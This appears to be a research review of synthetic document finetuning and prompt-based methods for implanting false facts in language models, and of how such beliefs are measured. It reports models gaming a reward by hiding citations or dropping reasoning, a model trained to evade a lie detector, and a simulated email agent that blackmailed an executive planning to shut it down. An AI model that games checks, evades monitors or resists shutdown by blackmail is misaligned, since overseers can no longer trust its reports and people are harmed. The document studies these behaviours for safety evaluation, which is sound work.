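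The researchers had fitted one lens to the original model, using 24 short texts, and applied it to all the others. To check whether training had made this lens inaccurate, they fitted a new one to each trained model, and the results hardly changed. This makes a technical fault less likely, but it doesn't settle what a low count means. The lens is designed to find what a model is disposed to write, and training a model to write confidently about false facts could change that disposition without changing whatever else the model represents about them.

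The count was also a poor predictor of which facts the prompt-tag model would defend. Across 80 facts, the rank correlation between a fact's count and how often it survived two objections was 0.03, which is almost no relationship. After further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so facts that produced more falsity words tended to survive less often. The original model had the highest counts and kept the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations. The lens could therefore be used to distinguish a model that rejects nearly all the false facts from one that often goes along with them, but it wasn't reliable for individual facts.

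The word list may also miss some kinds of disbelief. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed words such as "fictional" when an assistant played a character other than itself. If a model were only pretending that cakes bake at 450°F, the lens might therefore show "fictional" or "pretend" rather than "wrong". Running the test on a model told to pretend would show whether the falsity count can detect pretence.

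### How far researchers trust these tools

Researchers now generally judge probes by how well they work on data unlike their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes this over accuracy on similar data, citing the failures on negation. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), transferring truth probes between datasets is still difficult, and researchers disagree about whether models represent truth along one direction or in a more complicated way.

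Some causal evidence supports the Jacobian lens. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations, models sometimes showed harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden. But the lens's inventors call it imperfect, partly because its basic form can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, likewise describes what the lens finds as only an approximation of the model's actual cognitive space.

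A model can also learn to evade such tools. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to defeat it. The paper recommends using the method as one of several signals in an audit. Probe results for SDF are more credible because SDF doesn't train a model against any probe. Those results would lose much of their value if someone chose training recipes by how well the resulting models passed the probes.

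For implanted facts, the most useful next step would be to combine probing with steering. Researchers could push an SDF model's activations for the 450°F claim towards "false" and then ask the model for the smart oven code. If the preset returned to 350°F while the bread and pizza settings stayed the same, the pattern found by the probe would be functioning as a belief. If nothing changed, the pattern would correlate with the implanted fact but have no effect on how the model uses it.

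## Which facts take hold, and what in the training decides it?

SDF did worst on egregious falsehoods in nearly every test, but the plausibility categories are rough. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for a number they could calculate from the unedited model to predict how well each of their 24 facts would take hold.

The researchers tried two predictors. The first was the model's own rating of the fact's plausibility, from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true), which predicted the results only weakly. For the second, they used the two-option questions and averaged the log-probability the unedited model gave to the option with the implanted fact, rather than recording which option it chose. This average predicted the results well.

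Log-probabilities can show differences between options that the model would never choose. If the model gives one fact a probability of 0.1 and another 0.0001, it would pick the other option in both cases, but the natural log-probabilities are −2.3 and −9.2, so training has to shift the model much further to implant the second fact.

To turn this measure into a prediction, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve with one adjustable number, β. In its simplest form the curve is

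predicted rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

where x is the plausibility measure on a suitable scale and β sets how steeply the rate climbs. If β is 1, facts with x at −2, 0 and 2 have predicted implanted belief rates of 12%, 50% and 88%. A straight line could predict rates below 0% or above 100%, but this curve can't. For most tests r² was near 0.6, which means that the fit accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts.

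Part of that fit is unsurprising, because the curve predicts the score after training rather than the increase. A fact to which the model already assigned a high probability would score well even if training did nothing. Predicting the increase would show more clearly how plausibility affects training. Still, the measure takes little compute, and a team choosing between candidate honeypot facts could calculate it before generating any documents.

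### How many documents does it take?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, the models' answers already matched the implanted subtle falsehoods and pre-cutoff events on most open-ended and two-option questions. More documents strengthened belief in egregious falsehoods and raised scores on context comparison, a test that shows the model both universe contexts.

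A larger corpus means both more training steps and more distinct text. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the number of steps fixed and repeated a smaller corpus. With 2,000 documents, the model trained on each one 20 times. This did little to weaken belief in the more plausible facts. But for the egregious claim that reviewers skip code beneath an "ignore below" comment, the implanted belief rate on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%. A model may be able to memorise 2,000 documents without changing what it predicts in a new one, which would matter most where pretraining has made its predictions strong.

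The size of the adapter mattered less than the amount of training. A rank-1 adapter, which has one sixty-fourth as many parameters as the standard rank-64 adapter, did much worse after one pass through the 40,000 documents but produced strong belief after ten.

Sutradhar and Roger found a different pattern with their prompt-tag model, which has to accept any fact in a marked slot of its prompt. With 40 training facts, the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt in 21% of responses after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Adding facts helped much more. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions was 65% with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. This makes sense if the model is learning a general habit of treating whatever is in the slot as true, which many different facts would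 teach better than many documents about a few facts.

### What do the documents need to contain?

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of a document matter by starting with a poor corpus and having Claude revise it in several ways, each aimed at a different fault. The original documents sometimes contradicted the universe context, supported the fact only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing contradictions and supporting the fact more directly each strengthened belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

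How credible the sources looked hardly mattered either. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources during training, so the researchers rewrote their final corpus in three ways. One version cited famous people and institutions, another cited believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. All three versions produced the same results.

Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, especially context comparison. The universe contexts are technical, so they may simply have been less similar to the plainer training text. The rewrite also made many documents more generic, which makes the cause harder to identify.

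Plain expository text about the false fact did worse than the same number of tokens of synthetic documents, so clear support for the fact isn't enough. An earlier experiment showed that variety also matters, mainly for indirect tests.

Invented conversations between a user and an assistant were as effective as documents at implanting facts when the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, as developers usually do, lowered the implanted belief rate.

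The unedited Llama model rated the training documents about most facts as highly synthetic when asked how machine-generated a sample of them looked, but it still adopted many of the same facts when trained on them. After training, the SDF models rated documents about the fact they were trained on as more realistic, and rated those about the Kansas vote and the FDA committee as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

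### Do larger models resist?

Slocum and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights and found that larger models adopted the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Scores on open-ended questions changed little with size because they were already high, while scores on two-option questions and context comparison rose. A more capable model might resist a false fact more, because it has learned more that contradicts it, but the researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning.

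Llama 3 70B scored highest among these families, but the researchers had developed their method on that model. Gemma and Qwen 3 without reasoning sometimes scored about 20% lower on two-option questions and context comparison.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models in the study, adopted the facts even more readily, and the largest model in the series adopted them most strongly. However, the researchers trained the series on conversations, which resemble the tests more closely than documents do, so the format may explain part of the difference.

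Teaching a model about SDF first didn't make it resist an implanted fact either. After the researchers trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique, the fact they implanted took hold as strongly as usual.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Nutter and colleagues applied SDF to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The model came to treat the documents' invented entities as real. But they were implanting a concern for animal welfare, not a fact that contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of 7 to 27 billion weights, warn that beliefs could be harder to implant in more capable models because those have stronger prior knowledge and are better at introspection.

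### Documents marked as false

Even if models are unaffected by how artificial a document looks, an explicit warning might affect them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the story that identified the untrue parts. They also tried labelling each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

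These warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the other facts. The models understood the warnings, since they readily called the documents untrustworthy when asked. Either they don't make that judgement during training, or they make it and absorb the content anyway.

A different intervention did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt containing the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt and ran the usual tests, the model no longer sided with the implanted fact.

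This experiment changed two things at once, the instruction and the format, so the researchers also tested the other combinations.

| Instruction in the training text | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Says the content is false | Weakens belief in egregious falsehoods only | Weakens belief in egregious falsehoods only |
| Also says to pretend it is true | Prevents belief in egregious falsehoods and weakens other facts on context comparison | Prevents belief in all categories |

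The instruction to pretend therefore has some effect in either format, but it fully prevents belief only in conversations.

### Could a role absorb the training?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the update applies to a role the model is playing. Training adjusts whichever parts of a model help produce the text, so if the model is pretending, most of the adjustment may go to the parts that handle role-play, leaving its ordinary truthful character unchanged. A document marked false doesn't require role-play, so the model would learn its content the way it learns other factual content.

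A simpler possibility is that the prompt makes the replies easier to predict. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model predicts the text badly. An assistant that has just read the false story and been told to go along with it can already predict its replies fairly well, so training changes the weights less. The prompt would then protect the model whether or not it created a role.

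Sutradhar and Roger's work offers some support for this. In their training data, each document followed a prompt that stated its fact and didn't mention pretending. At their chosen learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), the model's belief rose only when the fact was in the prompt. At two higher rates, it also believed the fact without the prompt. To distinguish between the explanations directly, researchers could repeat the pretend experiment with a system prompt that presents the story as true. If the fact still didn't take hold, a pretend role wouldn't be needed to explain why.

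*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether a model can associate a falsehood with a character. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. In one case, the claim was that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid to work. Half of the 16 test questions were about what Qwen3 believes, and half were about the chemistry itself. The experimenters asked the questions under five conditions. Two used system prompts telling the model that it was Qwen3, one told it that it was Claude, one told it to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could, and one had no system prompt.

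Under all five conditions, the model reported that Qwen3 holds the mistaken view. It gave that view as its own answer most often when told to role-play, and more often when the prompt said the model was Qwen3 than when the prompt said it was Claude or there was no prompt. This fits the idea that a model can attach a falsehood to a character. If the model had absorbed the claim and ignored the statement that it was false, the name in the prompt should have made no difference.

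The pattern had exceptions. The model repeated the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompt, perhaps because the misconception is so widespread. A harmless claim about haemoglobin hardly took hold. Claims that could hurt a user, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only above 200°C, had much less effect than most harmless ones. Written reasoning also slowed adoption. Without it, the model gave the false answer under the Qwen3 prompts by step 500 of training, but with it the model took more than 3,000 steps to give that answer as often. The experimenters had expected a stronger effect and regard the result as mostly negative.

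It's also unclear whether the model was playing a character. Qwen3-32B is Qwen3 whether or not a system prompt says so, yet it seldom made the mistake without one. The experimenters acknowledge that it may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents. They suggest training the identity into the weights and then testing the model without a system prompt.

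The experiment therefore makes the role hypothesis more plausible but doesn't show that a role explains the results of pretend training. The correction was also in a different place than in the documents marked false. With a notice at the top of a page, the paragraphs below still present the falsehood as fact, whereas "Qwen3 wrongly believes this" corrects the claim in the same sentence. That difference alone might explain why the model kept the two apart.

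A related experiment suggests that a model uses most of the facts it learns in every role it plays. The experimenters taught the model true facts from 2025, along with the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model that faithfully played Qwen3 should have declined to answer questions about those facts. Before training, it declined 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the system prompt. Afterwards, it declined 5% or 6% of the time when told it was Qwen3, 2% when told it was Claude, and never without a system prompt. Even when told to role-play Qwen3, it declined only 17% of the time.

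### Reading a claim instead of training on it

The same experimenters tried putting the documents about Qwen3 in the user's first message instead of training the model on them. The model again reported that Qwen3 holds the mistaken view, but it did not adopt the view itself under any system prompt. The comparison is uneven because the prompt held at most 30,000 tokens, while the training corpus held about 20 million. The model may also treat many strange documents about itself as suspect when they come from a user. Documents describing a habit, such as refusing harmless questions about China, could change the model's behaviour even when they were only in the prompt.

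Text in the prompt can change what models say on other subjects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. But these topics were mostly matters of opinion, where a model can agree with a text without contradicting any facts it has learned.

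Even when two sources of information lead to the same answer, they may not lead to equally firm beliefs. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures this firmness as a number of observations. If a model is told that something happens at a rate r, and treats this as worth n observations, then after seeing it happen k times in m new trials its estimate should be

(n × r + k) / (n + m)

In the study, a rate stated in the prompt counted as much as 54 observations when the researchers asked one question. A stated rate of 50% should then rise to 73% after 46 new trials in which the event happened every time, because (27 + 46) / 100 = 0.73. When the researchers asked another question with the same correct answer, no amount of evidence changed the model's response. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a record of individual outcomes changed how the model continued the record but barely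 changed its stated estimate, while counts of the same outcomes did change the estimate.

Researchers could use the same method to compare prompting with SDF. They could state a false rate in one model's prompt, implant it in another model through documents, and show both models the same contrary observations. This would quantify the difference in robustness between the two methods seen in the debate and warning tests.

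### Damage to what the model knows is real

Even a single implanted fact can cause reality drift, in which a model starts to treat unrelated made-up things as real. For each named thing, e, Nutter and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers "real" and "fictional":

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They average p(e) over several wordings and system prompts. The model's separation is its average for real things minus its average for fictional or made-up ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting the averages cancels any general preference for the word "real". Drift is the separation lost in training.

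Sutradhar and Roger applied the measure to 25 SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They paired 24 invented things with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy.

| Model | Average p(e), real things | Average p(e), invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
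| SDF, one fact per model | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models still recognised real things, but they rated invented ones as about one-third likely to exist. Their separation of real things from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change noticeably, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

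Similarly, after the persona experiments implanted a new fact, the model answered questions about untaught facts more confidently but no more accurately.

The damage went further when Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B. On average, separation fell from 0.87 to 0.67, and the mean score on capability tests fell from 79% to 64%. The model's preferences also became less decisive, dropping from 65 to 31 on a 0-to-100 scale that measures how far its choices between pairs of items were from a coin toss.

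Most of this damage seems to come from applying SDF to a finished assistant rather than from learning something false. When Nutter and colleagues trained the adapter on the pretrained model instead, separation was 0.81, capability 78% and decisiveness 60. The implanted belief was somewhat weaker, at 82% compared with 93%. They also trained a model on synthetic documents about animal welfare before its assistant training, as a developer might. The model believed in the invented things from those documents, but its average belief in other invented things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model trained without the documents.

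To count as a belief, an implanted fact should behave like knowledge from ordinary training. A person who learns that a new mineral exists doesn't start to believe in other minerals that nobody has described. In the Qwen models that Nutter and colleagues trained to have hidden behaviours, SDF raised belief in the documents' invented entities to 95%, but belief in unrelated made-up entities was 59%. A general tendency to accept made-up entities could therefore account for much of the apparent success. When the adapter was trained on the pretrained model, the figures were 98% and 23%, which is much better evidence that the model had learned something specific.

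Truth probes on these Qwen models' activations also showed less separation between real and made-up things, mainly because the average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The models may therefore have become more likely to say that made-up things exist without representing them as much more real.

Credulity is easier to mistake for implanted belief with some facts than with others. A credulous model might accept Dr. Elena Marconi and her Fibonacci research as readily as any other plausible name. But credulity wouldn't explain why a model prefers 450°F to 350°F, since a model that accepted everything would have no reason to choose the false temperature over the true one. For stories that depend on invented people or institutions, researchers could ask the same questions about a similar story they never implanted and count only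 the difference in acceptance as belief.

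## Can a model pass the tests without believing the fact?

A test of belief is useful only if models that lack the belief usually fail it. This is harder to ensure when researchers have trained a model to behave exactly as the test requires. Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-tag model is a good case because they tested it before and after training it on their own criterion for belief.

### One model for any fact

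The researchers wanted this model to treat any fact in a marked slot of its prompt as its own knowledge. To build it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games. Other Claude models then wrote a universe context and up to 500 documents for each fact the researchers used. The researchers trained the model to predict only the document that followed each slot, so it learned to write text from a world in which the slot's contents were true. The main version trained on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts.

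Training on documents alone taught the model to follow the slot, but also to mention it. The researchers therefore added ordinary instructions in which the slot was missing, empty or irrelevant, and trained the model to answer them as the original model did. They also included some documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the slot as a sign of falsehood.

The strict score counts an answer only if it acts on the fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it names the prompt as the source. Suppose the prompt states that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. The answer that Apple turned 28 in 2023 passes, but it fails if the model first writes "the provided facts state" that Apple began in 1995.

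This rule lowers scores considerably. In one experiment, the original Qwen3-8B model acted on the fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. With a version of the method trained on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the model acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but its strict score never rose above 20%. In most of the answers where the larger model seemed to believe the fact, it was openly deferring to the prompt.

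The strict score can also miss real beliefs. People who believe what they read in this morning's newspaper may still say where they read it, especially if the news surprised them. Similarly, a model that cites a source can tell where the fact came from, but it doesn't necessarily doubt the fact.

### Results on new facts

The score on simple questions about new facts rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. Beyond the first 100 facts, it grew by about 10 points for each tenfold increase. Sutradhar and Roger define their belief rate by the strict score, but an appendix gives lower strict figures for the same kind of question, about 54% (rather than 65%) after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. The higher figures therefore probably include some answers that cite the slot.

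The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which could have made them easier. The researchers therefore also tested 50 false claims from two public datasets, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. The strict score on these claims rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000. The effect of training thus carried over to false claims from other sources, though the model did better on the kind it had trained on.

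The format of the fact mattered too. When the researchers replaced the single sentence in the slot with a news article or a policy document, the strict score fell from 77% to about 40%.

### Comparison with a model trained on one fact

The researchers compared the prompt-tag model with their 25 single-fact SDF models. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the prompt-tag model used egregious falsehoods, subtle falsehoods and pre-cutoff events nearly as often as the SDF models did. In downstream tasks, such as debugging code, it cited the slot far more often and so scored lower.

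The prompted model also scored lower than the SDF models on post-cutoff events in every test, although these are usually the easiest facts to implant. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knows nothing else about such events, so it attributes the fact to its prompt. If so, part of the gap comes from the ban on citing the prompt and may be weak evidence of whether the model accepts the fact.

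The SDF models also kept asserting their implanted facts more often when users objected. In a separate run, the prompt-tag model still asserted the false fact after two objections in 47% of conversations. But persistence is weak evidence of belief when the model offers no reasons. In one conversation, the prompt-tag model defended its claim that Netflix began in Los Gatos in 1998 mostly by repeating that the statement was accurate and that reliable sources agreed.

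### Rewarding the model for not citing its source

To stop the model from citing the slot, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, for a total of 38,400 over 150 training steps. A judge read each answer and the model's reasoning, then gave a reward of 1 if the answer acted on the fact without naming its source and 0 otherwise. Some prompts had no relevant fact, and on those the model earned the reward by matching the original model's answer.

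Citations became rarer, including on kinds of question not used in training. The models trained this way came from three families and scored between 74% and 100% on the public false claims. When the slot held articles and policy documents, the Qwen and Llama models scored at least 69%.

The researchers trusted these scores less than the earlier ones because the reward was nearly identical to their main measure of belief. A model can earn the reward by coming to treat the fact as its own knowledge, or by learning never to mention the slot. They also cite earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so reasoning that never mentions the slot doesn't prove that the model believes the fact.

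Failed training attempts show how easily a model can pass the tests without believing the fact. An early reward gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The share of answers that acted on the fact reached 95%, but on direct questions between 78% and 93% of those answers cited the prompt. Another version required at least 200 characters of reasoning. The model met this requirement with text that contained little reasoning, and 17% of the answers that earned the reward did not genuinely act on a belief. With a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 100%, but the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left little text in which it could cite the prompt.

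Fewer citations on new questions don't show whether the final model learned to believe the fact or only to stay silent, since a habit of silence would also carry over to new questions. Tests in which silence doesn't help are more informative, and their results were mixed. The model kept the fact after two objections in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. When the user's question presupposed the truth, the model's answers agreed with the implanted fact slightly less often than before. The Jacobian lens found few words about falsity in the model's activations, but that measure has its own problems.

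Sutradhar and Roger also tried a practical use in a simulated office, where the Qwen3.6-27B version ran an email account and discovered that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The researchers used the slot to state that the scenario was a real deployment. The model used the affair for blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the statement, which is too small a difference to show an effect. The model had rarely said that it suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to remove. The researchers don't claim that the model believes implanted facts about its own situation.

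The researchers found one way to avoid directly rewarding a model for passing a test. They trained separate SDF models on single facts, then trained one prompt-tag model to imitate those models' answers. The prompt-tag model's belief rate came close to that of the SDF models. The SDF models may really have adopted the facts, but a good imitation of them could still be shallow. The researchers abandoned the method because training a consistent SDF model for every fact was too expensive.

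### When a test becomes a target

The same problem arises with any measure of belief. Suppose 90% of models that believe a fact would pass a certain test, and 10% of models that don't believe it would also pass. If a model is equally likely to be of either kind, a pass raises the probability that it believes the fact from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose researchers reward models for passing, and 80% of the models without the belief learn to pass. A pass then raises the probability that a model believes the fact from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The training may also have made more models believe the fact, which would raise the starting 50%, but researchers can no longer use this test to find out.

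A more demanding test doesn't solve the problem if researchers then use it to train or otherwise shape the model. Rewarding a model for good Fermi estimates would teach it to mention the fact in Fermi estimates, and rewarding it for winning debates would teach it to be stubborn.

Ordinary SDF doesn't train models against the tests, but researchers compare recipes by their test scores and keep the best one. This also favors models that pass the tests, though more weakly than training would, because researchers are choosing among a few recipes rather than rewarding thousands of answers.

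### What happens to unclear answers

Even with an untouched test, the result depends on whether researchers drop unclear answers or keep them in the denominator. The choice can even change which of two methods looks better, as with these invented results for 100 answers each:

| | Implanted fact | Reference fact | Unclear | Rate without unclear answers | Rate with unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
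| Method A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40% |
| Method B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% |

Slocum and colleagues drop ambiguous answers in the tests that use a judge. Sutradhar and Roger keep every question in the denominator so that it is the same for all their models. They use the earlier study's definition of an ambiguous answer, but the published rates would still differ even if a judge labeled the same answers identically in both studies. The ban on citing the prompt lowers Sutradhar and Roger's rates further. A rate of 60% in their study could therefore reflect a stronger effect than a rate of 70% in the earlier one.

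Neither rule is wrong, and if researchers published all three counts, readers could calculate either rate. They could also work out that for method A, between 40 and 90 answers agree with the implanted fact, depending on how many of the unclear ones do.

### Mistakes by the judge

The judge is a language model and makes mistakes of its own. If the true share of answers that side with the implanted fact is p, the judge correctly recognises a share s of them, and it wrongly credits a share f of the others, then the share it reports will be

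s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose s is 95% and f is 5%. A reported share of 86% then corresponds to a true share of 90%, which is a small correction. But a reported share of 9% corresponds to a true share of about 4%, so more than half of the apparent successes would be mistakes. These errors matter most for low scores, such as those of an unedited model or a method that hardly works.

The judge's mistakes also matter if they are more common with one model than with another. A model trained to avoid obvious citations may still use vaguer ones that the judge misses. In one answer that passed the strict score, the model calculated the years between the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python. The slot stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model's reasoning gave that date "as per the given account". The user had asked for an answer "based on this account", so the model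 may have been echoing the question. Still, the slot was the only account it had, so a stricter judge could reasonably have failed the answer.

The information given to the judge may also affect its verdict. Slocum and colleagues tell the judge for causal questions and Fermi estimates which of the two stories is false. The judge in the later study compares the answer with two unlabelled descriptions. Researchers could test this effect by grading the same answers with the labels removed, and again with them swapped.

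Sutradhar and Roger checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report an error rate. Slocum and colleagues print the judge's instructions in full but don't describe checking its decisions by hand. It would be useful to have two people grade a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them, then report how often the judge's grades differed from theirs for each model.

### Tuning on the tests

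The judge's instructions for Fermi estimates include a passage headed "IMPORTANT CHANGE", which says that failing to mention the false fact should not count as believing the true one. They also give examples from the cake story, such as 450°F for the implanted fact and 350°F for the reference fact. The researchers apparently revised the instructions to correct mistakes they noticed while grading. This probably made the judge more accurate, but it also means the cake story was later scored on a test it had helped to shape.

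Choosing the best of several methods by their scores on a test can inflate the chosen method's score on that test. Slocum and colleagues chose the best of 20 system prompts by its score on context comparison, and they also report context comparison scores as a result. If all 20 prompts were equally good and chance moved each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 9 points too high on average. This error would favour prompting over SDF, but only on context comparison.

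The researchers also tried several versions of SDF and mechanistic editing and kept the best of each. SDF probably gained the most from this, because it has more parts to adjust, including the variety of documents, the tag and the amount of web text. SDF also worked on other model families, so the recipe isn't specific to Llama, the family they developed it on. But most of those experiments used six of the same facts and the same kinds of question, so they can't show whether the recipe is partly tuned to the tests.

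### Controls for a sound study

Five comparisons would deal with most of these problems. Each of the two studies has some of them.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Slocum and colleagues | Sutradhar and Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | The model would have given the same answers anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Model told to pretend | Role-play is enough to pass | Yes, on some behavioural tests | No |
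| Implanted true facts | The training itself, rather than the falsity of the fact, explains the result | Only for the adversarial probe | Mainly for the Jacobian lens |
| Ordinary facts of matched obscurity | The test asks more of implanted facts than ordinary knowledge could meet | No, only unmatched facts for the probe | No |
| Tests withheld from development | The method is tuned to the tests | No | Partly |

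The later study's most important omission is a model told to pretend the fact is true, since Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that knows the fact "instead of role-playing". Their original model was given the false fact but not told to pretend or to hide the source. A fairer comparison would prompt the original model to treat the fact as true and never mention the prompt. If it scored as well as the trained model, the strict score would mostly be measuring how well a model follows instructions.

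A model might also role-play without being told to. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) discusses the theory that models constantly look for the character that best fits the context. A context full of confident assertions could bring out a character who accepts them, and training could strengthen that response without changing what the model takes to be true in other contexts. The paper looks for a way to distinguish a model that is only playing a role from one that has internalized it.

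Implanted true facts would also be useful in tests other than the probes. Researchers could write 40,000 documents about a real but little-known ballot result, train a model on them, and run the same debates and Fermi estimates as for the false Kansas story. If the model defended both results equally well, the training would explain why it kept defending them. If it defended only the true one, its existing knowledge would be weakening the false one.

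Ordinary facts need no special training, and the tests can stay the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether SDF has worked takes essentially the same techniques as checking whether an unmodified model has a particular belief. Choosing the facts is harder. The temperature for baking a cake appears on far more web pages than the FDA committee's vote on Relyvrio, so a model may hold the baking fact far more firmly. One of the models in the later study, OLMo 2, has public training data, so researchers could count how often each fact appears and pick ordinary facts with similar counts.

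The later study's test facts were not in the training data, and the researchers excluded any that closely resembled a training fact. The main tests also used different kinds of questions from those used in reinforcement learning. But the tests and the reinforcement learning shared the same strict scoring rule, which a model could learn to exploit.

A stronger design would fix the training recipe, the judge's instructions and the scoring rule before anyone saw the final tests. For example, one team could develop its method on 12 of the 24 facts from Slocum and colleagues. A second team could then write new kinds of task for the other 12 and run them once.
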